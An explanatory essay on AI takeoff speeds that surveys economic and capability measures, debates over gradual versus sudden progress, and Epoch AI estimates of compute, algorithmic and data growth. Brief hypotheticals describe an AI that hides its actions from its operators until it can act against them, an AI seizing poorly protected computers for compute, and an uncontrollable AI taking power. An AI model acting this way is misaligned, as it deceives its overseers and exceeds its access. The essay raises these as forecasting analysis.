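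There is still a good case for measuring takeoff by economic output. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses output because it correlates with military power, technological progress and how much a civilisation can produce. Davidson also expects growth to stay steady or slow without advanced AI, so if growth accelerated with no other apparent cause, AI would be the likely explanation.

Published growth figures can settle disagreements too. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas explain their bet that US output per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. It would be much harder to agree on who had won a bet about the arrival of superintelligence.

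In a later review of his own post, Kokotajlo reports that he did not persuade Christiano, who still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. His reason was that companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier kinds of product, so each generation of AI could affect the economy before a much better one existed. If Christiano is right, economic output would give some warning, but if AI improves faster than companies can deploy it, output will mainly reflect changes that have already happened.

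### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* avoids some of this confusion by separating capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve as they approach and pass those of people. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects on the world grow from significant to transformative. He suggests that a significant economic effect would be adding about $5 trillion a year to world output, and a transformative one would be raising the growth rate about tenfold.

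He measures impact takeoff in calendar time by counting the years it takes economic growth to rise from 5% a year to 20%. Growth of 5% is well above the recent rate of about 3%, and should not count if it is only a recovery from a war or disaster. He expects people to struggle to keep up with events when growth reaches 20%.

A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. The impact takeoff might be slower if regulation or safety concerns keep capable AI out of most workplaces and then relax over several decades. It might be faster if adoption speeds up as AI improves. Suppose that AI becomes useful in 2030 and transformative in 2035, and that firms need eight years to adopt the useful AI but only four to adopt the transformative AI. The effects arrive in 2038 and 2039, so a five-year capability takeoff produces a one-year impact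 takeoff. In Davidson's most extreme case, regulation prevents almost all economic effects until an AI that people cannot control suddenly takes power.

Impact takeoff can also differ between fields, because armies and hospitals face different rules and need different equipment. Past technologies were often slow to have large effects. Sarma and colleagues cite research showing that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They caution that software can spread much faster, and that very capable AI might help deploy itself.

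Moll and Imas believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that economic growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline for advanced economies. That would still be a large change, because growth of 4.7% a year would double output in 15 years. But if world output grew at that rate, there would be no takeoff by Christiano's test in those 15 years.

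Even very widespread automation might not produce a four-year doubling of economic output. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, describes an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15% a year, a rate that would double it in about five years. Takeoff would already be well under way by Davidson's capability measure, which starts when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks.

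Davidson thinks impact takeoff is probably the more important of the two, but harder to forecast because it depends much more on bottlenecks and people's decisions about deployment (*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*).

### Years of technology per calendar year

Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, measures one impact, the advance of physical technology. Cotra finds "AGI" and "superintelligence" too vague to use as milestones, and thinks it is hard to say how superhuman an AI is without naming what it could achieve.

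The measure, as in Cotra's mid-2028 example, is how many years of progress at the old human pace happen in one calendar year. The old pace is the average over roughly the last 20 years. If fields advanced as far in one calendar year as they would have in 30 years at the old pace, that would count as 30 years of progress.

Cotra draws the three views in that example as curves. The fast curve stays almost flat for months while AI improves its own software, and then rises steeply. The slow curve starts to rise before mid-2028, as machines take over physical work, and climbs more gradually. The no-takeoff curve stays close to one year of progress per calendar year.

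This measure converts a lead in AI into a lead in technology. If the leading country makes ten years of progress per calendar year, a six-month lead equals five years of technology. At 400 years of progress per calendar year, it equals 200. Cotra thinks that a lead of centuries in weapons technology would probably let a country impose its will on everyone else. The case for slowing AI down also depends on how fast technology advances. In a fast takeoff, a delay of a year or two might let societies absorb the technology of 2100 before they had to deal with the technology of 2200. Without a takeoff, the same delay would help them much less.

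No statistical office publishes years of progress, so experts would have to estimate how long people would have taken to make the same advances without AI. An average could also hide large differences between fields. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development, which needs slow experiments. Kokotajlo's objection also applies to this measure. On Cotra's fast curve, physical technology hardly changes until AI is already vastly superhuman, so the measure would give little warning when people most needed it.

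### Choosing a clock for a decision

Courts, parliaments and treaty negotiators work in calendar time. A takeoff of three calendar years is shorter than one US presidential term, even if it lasts 60 years in economic time.

To show how a faster pace of events would affect decision-making, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compresses the events of 1925 to 2025 into a hypothetical ten years. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

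Technological progress might speed up tenfold while people still think and learn at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. AI advisers might help, but human brains and institutional schedules would still limit how quickly people could make good decisions.

The total amount of change can matter as well as the time available. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that the costs of a transition plausibly rise with its speed. Its example is the China Shock, in which growing Chinese imports disrupted labour markets. Some economists think the shock was so costly partly because it was fast. An employment ministry therefore needs to know how many workers will have to change jobs and how many calendar years they will have to do so. Rapid change might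 also temporarily give political elites more power, which they could use to take control of institutions before laws adapted.

Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety and security measures on what AI can do, because a dangerous capability can have serious consequences before many people use it. Policies on jobs and education can follow AI's measured effects on the economy, because those effects leave more time to observe and adjust. An AI researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, but a security agency that planned by the economist's date would be 15 years late.

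## Gradual progress and sudden jumps

How long a takeoff lasts is separate from how smoothly AI improves during it. Progress is gradual if each new system is somewhat better than the last. It contains a jump, or discontinuity, if a single step equals many years of progress at the earlier rate.

The table gives an invented example of each combination. In every example, takeoff runs from 100 to 200 points on some scale of ability, and AI was gaining 4 points a year before takeoff began.

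| | Gradual | With a jump |
|---|---|---|
| **Long** | 4 points a year for 25 years | 4 points a year for 5 years, then 60 points at once, then 4 points a year for another 5 years (10 years in all) |
| **Short** | 1 point in the first month, 2 in the second, 3 in the third and so on (14 months in all) | 4 points in the first year, then 96 points at once (1 year in all) |

A short, gradual takeoff could come from scaling alone. One reader commenting on the 2024 post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* imagines that the first AI to transform the world takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> computing operations to train and superintelligence takes 10<sup>34</sup>, only about three times as many. The two might then arrive a year apart without any leap between one model and the next. A long takeoff could include a jump if a new algorithm suddenly made AI much better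 but further progress had to wait for new chips and power stations.

The two properties create different problems for safety. In a short, gradual takeoff, developers can learn from slightly weaker systems but have little time to act on what they learn. In a long takeoff with a jump, they may have years to prepare, but they may learn little about the systems after the jump by testing the ones before it.

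### How "slow" came to mean "smooth"

Writers on takeoff have often used "slow" and "fast" to describe both how long takeoff lasts and how gradual it is. The economist Robin Hanson, for example, is usually placed on the "slow" side, although he has predicted that AI will make the world economy double in between a month and a year. Christiano, in his output test, uses "slow" to describe the shape of the growth curve.

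The 2024 post complains that the term "slow takeoff" will mislead policymakers, as it long misled its author, into thinking that such a takeoff takes more calendar time. The post recommends "smooth" and "sharp" instead. It suggests that a smooth takeoff might well be quicker, because AI would start contributing to AI research earlier. Some commenters disliked these words too, since "smooth" sounds manageable. One proposed stating the length directly, as in "months-long takeoff". Another pointed out that smooth progress can still be hard to predict if the rate of innovation varies.

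Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. This is true if superintelligence arrives on the same date either way, because the curve for a slower takeoff must then be higher at every earlier point. Yudkowsky objected that the date is not fixed. In his picture, the curve for a slower takeoff starts rising slightly before the curve for a sudden one and peaks later.

Christiano also treats the two properties as separate, and his forecasts for them moved in opposite directions. In his comment on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff, as measured by the output test. He also said his probability of AI leaping ahead with almost no intermediate stages had kept falling and was now below 10%, depending on the exact definition.

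### Why a worse version might come first

Christiano argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discussed passage by passage. He starts by observing that a slightly worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than the machine itself. Many developers are trying to make AI more useful, and they can improve its accuracy, speed, cost or range of tasks. If a large gain were available for a small effort, one of them would probably have taken it already. So before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have built one that is a little less intelligent.

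The argument also depends on the claim that the slightly worse AI would change the world almost as much. If so, incredibly powerful AI will arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

Human evolution looks like a counterexample to gradual progress. Chimpanzees are our close relatives, but only humans have built spacecraft. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability. A selection process can steadily improve the traits it selects for while other abilities change abruptly as a side effect. AI developers aim for usefulness, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily.

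### Thresholds and small differences in design

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects advanced AI to have precursors but argues that their effects need not be proportionate. An AI built with 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the final system's ability. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained little that was new, yet it broke the trend in Go performance. Similarly, the Wright brothers' early prototypes were not simply slower versions of their first successful aeroplane.

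A steady rise in ability can have sudden effects if the surroundings contain a threshold. One of Yudkowsky's examples is an AI that wants to act against its operators. If it can hide only 95% of what it is doing, it has good reason to wait. A small further gain in ability would let it hide everything and act, with an enormous effect on the outcome.

Some of this disagreement is about which quantity should be smooth. Christiano mainly means usefulness, while Yudkowsky means a chain from technology to ability to impact, in which any link can be uneven. AI companies now earn billions of dollars from systems far short of superintelligence, as one would expect from Christiano's argument. But selling a chatbot doesn't require the abilities in Yudkowsky's examples, so these revenues are weak evidence about what happens when AI acquires them.

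For Yudkowsky, the most important threshold is the point at which an AI can improve itself. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. Whether the reaction grew or died away depended on k, the average number of further atoms split by the neutrons from each atom that splits. When k is 0.9994, every 10,000 splittings lead to 9,994 more and the reaction dies away, but when k is 1.0006, they lead to 10,006 and it grows until someone stops it. The builders could move from the first case to the second by adding a layer of uranium or pulling a control rod out by another foot.

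The reactor also shows that crossing a threshold need not produce a jump. After k passed 1, the neutron count doubled smoothly every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) explains that a small share of the neutrons emerge late, and the reaction could grow only as fast as those arrived. If k had been 1.0006 without them, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Delays between rounds of improvement could slow an AI's growth in a similar way, though Yudkowsky does not claim that AI will behave like uranium.

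In *Hard Takeoff*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky argues that self-improvement should either peter out or accelerate enormously, an event he calls "FOOM". Anything in between would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate. He adds several reasons why an AI's progress might change suddenly:

- As with human brains, a few final changes to a design might turn a mediocre thinker into an outstanding one.
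- An AI might become able to do AI theory itself, and so redesign the whole of its own thinking instead of adjusting parts of it.
- It might suddenly gain far more computing power. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that needs fifty years to make its planned improvements and then takes over poorly protected computers across the internet. If 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times as fast, the fifty years would still shrink to five.

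Yudkowsky admits that nobody can calculate the path such an AI would take. When a commenter asked how he could then rule out a gentler path, he answered that people would be comfortable with only a narrow range of the possible paces, and an AI's pace is unlikely to fall in that range by chance. That is a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about the returns to AI research. The argument gets weaker as researchers measure those returns, and it doesn't apply to the years when people still do most of the work and so set the pace.

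### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated takeoff at length in 2008. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over from Hanson as the main defender of gradual progress. But much of the original debate was about whether a single project would leave the rest of the world behind.

Yudkowsky (2013) describes two extremes. In a local takeoff, a few projects work in secret on designs so different that they can't use one another's improvements. One project finds an algorithm that lets its AI improve itself, and a seven-day lead grows into a large technological gap. In a global takeoff, many projects use similar designs and sell each other their improvements. Most of each AI's improvement comes from outside it, and projects that fall behind can catch up cheaply.

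There are precedents both for followers catching up and for leaders pulling further ahead. China's economy has grown faster than Australia's partly because it could import knowledge that other countries had already produced. Chimpanzees could not import the genes that improved human brains, so the gap between them and humans kept widening. Hanson expects AI to resemble trade between countries. In his view, intelligence consists of many separate skills, and to pull ahead, a small project would have to improve most of them faster than everyone else in the world combined.

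Yudkowsky leans towards the local extreme, mainly because he expects self-improvement to produce gains so quickly that nobody could catch up. If a discovery led to superintelligence in five seconds, a rival would be very unlikely to make the same discovery in that time. He acknowledges that open-source chess programs improved faster because their developers shared code, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view.

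Both local and global takeoffs can be gradual or sudden. One company could pull away from its rivals through hundreds of small improvements that it keeps secret, which would be local but gradual. A researcher could also publish an algorithm that made every company's AI far better within a month, which would be a global jump. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* treats four questions separately: whether there is an intelligence explosion, whether there is a discontinuity without self-improvement, how fast the economy grows, and whether many comparable AI systems share power.

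### Jumps in the history of technology

If sudden jumps are rare in other technologies, that is some reason to expect gradual progress in AI. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, substantially updated in 2020) looked for jumps in 38 trends, from building heights to the speed of transatlantic messages.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years early it came. In their example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been improving by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so

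size of the jump = (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95 years.

They called jumps of 10 to 100 years moderate and bigger ones large. They also called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough to show that the new point definitely departed from it.

Twenty of the 38 trends contained at least one moderate or large jump. Twelve contained a large, robust jump, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Nuclear weapons, for example, produced about 7,000 years of progress at once in the energy released per weight of explosive. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, put message speed about 2,000 years ahead of its trend. Another five events caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years (Grace 2020).

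These figures overstate how common jumps are, because the researchers chose trends because they seemed likely to contain them. Even so, each trend averaged only one large, robust jump per thousand years. The study found no jump of more than ten years' progress in either of its two AI trends, which were image recognition and the performance of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, the 2012 program that made neural networks popular, did not produce such a jump in image recognition, but only two earlier years of competition results were available for comparison.

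Large jumps occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that measured a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six that came closer to measuring a product's purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could clean in a day. This fits Christiano's claim that people improve what they are aiming at more steadily than anything else, though six trends are too few to establish it. Nuclear weapons also fit the claim, since they were not clearly a jump in explosive power per dollar.

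Whether progress counts as a jump also depends on which curve the researcher extends. The tonnage of the British navy's largest warships shows 11 jumps of more than ten years if the researcher extends a linear or exponential trend, but none if the trend is hyperbolic, a form of faster-than-exponential growth. Similarly, a rapid gain in AI might look like a jump to someone who expected steady growth, but not to someone who expected AI to speed up its own development.

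### The recent bend in AI's progress

The rate of progress can also increase without a large jump, as the land speed record shows. The record had been rising by 1.8 miles per hour each year, and soon after the first jet-powered car it began rising by 164. That car did not itself put the record ten years ahead of the earlier trend.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, used four measures to test whether something similar had happened to AI. The first was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The second was METR's time horizon for tasks that an AI completes half the time, which Epoch put on a logarithmic scale so that exponential growth would appear as a straight line. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

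Choices about which models to include can create or hide a trend, so Epoch prepared the data in four ways:

- Only models that beat every earlier model when they came out.
- The main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.
- The best score available on each day.
- A daily score that rises in a straight line from one record to the next, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

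Epoch then compared eight curves, from a single straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another result and repeated. This is a better test than seeing which curve fits past data most closely, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still forecast badly.

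Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures. Across those three, two straight lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the ECI, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others.

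WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not trained models much for these conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a change in pace hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked automatically, which makes it easy to train models on these tasks. AI progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

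The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. The first reasoning models came out in September 2024. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the acceleration to April 2024 on the ECI and October 2024 on METR's measure. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024 and notes that several models without built-in reasoning already follow that trend. Epoch cautions that developers were making several changes at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful answers.

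A bend in a trend is an acceleration, not a jump, because ability doesn't suddenly rise or fall at the bend. This example uses Epoch's two rates and a starting score of 130. The hypothetical jump adds 12 points, which equals two years of progress at the old rate.

| | At the change | 1 year later | 2 years later | 3 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend (6 points a year) | 130 | 136 | 142 | 148 |
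| Bend (14 points a year) | 130 | 144 | 158 | 172 |
| Jump of 12 points, then the old trend | 142 | 148 | 154 | 160 |

The jump gives people no time to react, but the bend leads to higher ability after 18 months, and the difference keeps growing. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled also describes a change in slope, meaning the rate of progress.

Epoch also found a one-off step, but it was small by AI Impacts' standards. A jump equal to ten years of progress at the old rate would be 60 points on the ECI, whereas only 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, from GPT-5, released in 2025. In a field moving this fast, a single step could fall far short of that and still have serious consequences.

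It is also hard to tell a one-time jump from the start of a faster trend when the change has only just happened. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers a result well above the trend on tasks that AI carries out independently. The trend might be speeding up, or the developer might have used an unusually large amount of compute that it could not keep increasing at that rate. Only results from later models can settle which explanation is right.

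## Compute, algorithms and data as drivers of progress

Until AI began to do much of the research itself, it improved because people used more compute, found better algorithms and gathered better data. Estimates of each input's contribution show how much progress would continue if one of them stopped growing.

### One year of progress

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and logarithms turn that multiplication into addition:

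log(effective compute) = log(training compute) + log(algorithmic efficiency).

The growth rates of compute and efficiency add up when expressed in powers of ten. If both grow tenfold, effective compute grows by two powers of ten, or 100 times.

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. A year of fivefold growth would raise that to 2.5 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If algorithms also became three times as efficient, effective compute would reach 7.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations.

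The rate of algorithmic progress is much less certain than the rate of compute growth. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2 and 50. The table combines several rates in that range with fivefold growth in compute.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Yearly gain in effective compute | In powers of ten | Share due to compute |
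|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 times | 0.70 + 0.30 = 1.00 | 70% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 | 59% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 0.70 + 1.00 = 1.70 | 41% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 0.70 + 1.70 = 2.40 | 29% |

Compute could thus account for more than two-thirds of the progress or less than a third. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply a 1.5-fold yearly gain in compute per dollar by a 2.5-fold rise in spending and a threefold gain in algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10 to be conservative. Their estimate is lower than the 15 in the table because it uses growth in spending on hardware generally, which has been slower than growth in the largest training runs.

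The fivefold trend in compute may not describe the most recent models well. Developers now publish little about their training runs, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. If so, better data and training methods probably produced much of the recent acceleration.

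### Where the compute comes from

The cost of a leading training run has been growing by a factor of about 3.5 a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 1.49 times as much performance each year. Multiplying the two gives 5.2, close to the observed fivefold annual growth in training compute. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three-quarters of that growth and better chips for the rest.

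Spending cannot keep rising at that rate for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) projects that the AI industry's capital spending will approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The large cloud companies that pay for most of it have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year. OpenAI's compute has grown faster, about fourfold a year, partly because it has taken a growing share of the world's chips.

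OpenAI and Anthropic can't increase their share of the world's AI compute indefinitely. If they together used 20% of it and quadrupled their use every year while the world total tripled, they would reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their use could grow only about as fast as the total. To keep quadrupling, they would need the whole industry to more than double its spending every year. Even if spending only doubled each year, $1 trillion in 2027 would become $8 trillion in 2030, about 8% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks spending could grow like this only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

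Computing performance per dollar has improved in spurts. Epoch AI finds that it rose by only 6% a year from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A late or disappointing generation of chips could therefore hold progress back for a year or more, even if the long-run average stayed at 49% a year. These figures use each chip's maximum specified speed, which real training runs don't reach.

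Chip production is a further limit. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has since grown about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (joining processors and memory into one unit) as two bottlenecks in 2025. Buyers also need data centres to house the chips, and one that draws a gigawatt takes about two years to build. More spending can therefore raise prices before it raises output. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. AI that automated chip research might eventually ease some of these limits.

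Developers have also trained for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of leading training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. If run length then stopped growing and developers did nothing to compensate, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6 (5 ÷ 1.4). They could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but they would have to buy or rent them in the same tight market.

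### How researchers measure algorithmic efficiency

Researchers estimate algorithmic efficiency by comparing how much compute different models needed to reach the same level of performance. The best-known estimate is from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected more than 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a statistical model relating performance to compute and time. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which means algorithms became about 2.8 times as efficient each year. Their 90% range for the halving time was 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to efficiency multiplying by between 1.5 and 64 each year.

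A simpler method is to pick a level of performance and find the least compute any model needed to reach it in each successive year. This requires fewer assumptions but leaves very few data points. GPT-5, for example, came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. The two companies may have had different methods all along, but extrapolating from this pair would treat the whole gap as a month of progress and imply that algorithms improve by a factor of 5<sup>12</sup>, or about 244 million, every year.

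Many statistical models assume that every company has equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could badly distort the results, and that progress might be up to nine times slower than one of Epoch AI's estimates.

The answer also depends on what the researcher counts:

- Most estimates mainly cover pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. They largely miss later stages, such as the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models. One estimate of the switch to reasoning models puts it on a par with a tenfold gain in compute on some science and mathematics tests.
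- Developers can train a model for particular benchmarks, so its scores may improve more than its usefulness.
- A small model can learn from the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT kept 97% of its larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Most calculations leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so they count this as a huge gain in efficiency. Yet distillation alone would not help a developer train a better model than the largest it already has.

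Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold improvement a year is higher than the estimate by Ho and colleagues mainly because it includes these later stages of training. It is an informed judgement that its author admits might change from one day to the next. Estimates from the different methods all put the improvement in efficiency at several-fold a year, but the methods share many weaknesses.

### Improvements that pay off only at scale

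Multiplying compute by efficiency works best when an improvement saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, but many improvements don't. Suppose researchers discover one new algorithm that halves the compute needed for a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, cuts it to a quarter at 10<sup>25</sup> and to an eighth at 10<sup>26</sup>. Comparing each year's largest model with the old algorithm would then show efficiency doubling whenever compute grew tenfold, even if researchers had discovered nothing else.

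The evidence that much past progress was of this kind comes from two sets of experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. In the first, the researchers trained small models with and without individual improvements, such as newer ways of adjusting a model's parameters or encoding word order. Most of the changes saved less than half the compute, and their gains overlapped. Multiplied together, the individual gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, a common design for language models before the transformer, but all the changes combined improved on it only 7.9-fold.

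The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a transformer. To reach a better one, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the largest training runs of 2023 gives the following gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352 times |
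| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 2.6 times |
| All together | about 3,360 times |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88% of the total gain, measured logarithmically. Ho and colleagues had found a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Better data might account for some of it.

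The exact figures are uncertain. The LSTM experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, so the researchers had to extrapolate about 100,000-fold to reach the scale of 2023. An earlier version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total at 6,930 times, about twice the current figure. The field might also have found better settings for large LSTMs if it had kept working on them. The central finding, that the transformer's advantage grew with scale, was measured directly, but only in small models.

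If this finding holds for large models, the rate of algorithmic progress depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. The paper considers a series of increasingly large transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each piece of text. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs rises by about 63% a year, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers of the same size, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

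Using figures from the earlier version of the paper, Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but would have doubled only about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10<sup>18</sup> operations. Almost all of the progress at the slower rate comes from the one-time switch to the transformer. Forethought suspects that the paper understates the role of scale, because the paper treats the mixture-of-experts design as a constant twofold gain, whereas later studies found gains of 7 or 20 times that continued to increase with compute.

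The pace of algorithmic progress matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a developer who stayed at the limit for five years would end up with 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, times the original effective compute. If efficiency doubled every 13 months, the factor would be about 25. At the slower rate, a limit on compute would hold back capabilities for longer than the usual estimates suggest. However, Forethought's slower rate comes from very small training runs and might differ at the size a treaty would allow.

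Scale can also determine which ideas researchers notice. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers tested mainly on small models in 2019. Its benefits were not obvious until models became large enough to run short of memory, and many models now rely on it. Larger training runs may therefore reveal useful algorithms that nobody could have recognised before. Forethought thinks this dependence on scale might make future progress either slower, because past gains relied on growing compute, or faster, because the ideas available at today's scale may be better than those found in smaller models.

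### Data

Some of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) compares two openly available models, Llama 2 and the newer Qwen3. Llama 2's training data was mostly loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3's also included vast amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Qwen3 does much better on benchmarks, but Millidge expects Llama 2 to contain more information about obscure forum posts from 2008.

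In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published method for building a model and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations of the two. At 10<sup>19</sup> operations, newer data reduced the compute needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12, and newer methods by a factor of 3.7. Using the newest data and method together reduced it by a factor of about 15, or 1.57 a year, which is much less than 44, the product of the two separate factors.

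These were small models, which benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text. Patel and Han also point out that better methods helped mainly by making very large training runs possible without errors or crashes, which their experiment could not measure. The ratio of 12 to 3.7 therefore probably exaggerates the importance of data in the leading models, though data clearly belongs in any account of progress.

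Developers also need more data as compute grows. Training a model takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word-piece in the training data. The usual rule is to increase parameters and data in the same proportion, so fivefold growth in compute calls for about 2.2 (√5) times as much data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the actual growth of training datasets at 2.5 times a year. At that rate, developers would need almost 100 times as much data after five years.

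People write new text much more slowly than that. Most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can improve a fixed archive. They can train on the best text repeatedly, but repeating it dozens of times works less well than training on a larger collection of lower average quality.

Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, might make up the shortfall. Leading developers already use it widely, but Patel and Han did not test how far it can extend a training dataset without harming the model, which they consider a crucial open question. Better algorithms may also help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an argument by Ho and colleagues that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from each piece of data, which would make a shortage less likely.

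Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data. Developers have to build environments, which are tasks that a model can attempt many times and be scored on. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) judged that the number of useful environments was limiting this training, but expected companies to build enough of them fairly soon. OpenAI and Anthropic now spend billions of dollars on data, including environments. A good environment can produce new training material as long as the developer has compute to run it. But someone has to design the task and a reliable way to score it, which is hard in fields such as management or diplomacy.

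Few forecasting models represent any of this. AI Futures acknowledges that its December 2025 model has no separate term for data and implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that including data would delay the forecast milestones a little, at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on. This was one reason Lifland's own median date was mid-2032 rather than the model's late 2030.

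### If compute growth slows

The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on how much algorithmic progress relies on that growth. The table starts with compute growing 5 times a year and algorithms improving 3 times a year, for combined progress of 15 times a year. The middle column halves compute growth on a logarithmic scale, from 5 times a year to 2.2. Percentages show the pace of progress relative to the original 15 times a year.

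| Share of algorithmic progress that relies on compute growth | Compute grows 2.2 times a year | Compute stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 times (70%) | 3 times (41%) |
| Half | 5.1 times (60%) | 1.7 times (20%) |
| All | 3.9 times (50%) | no growth in the long run (0%) |

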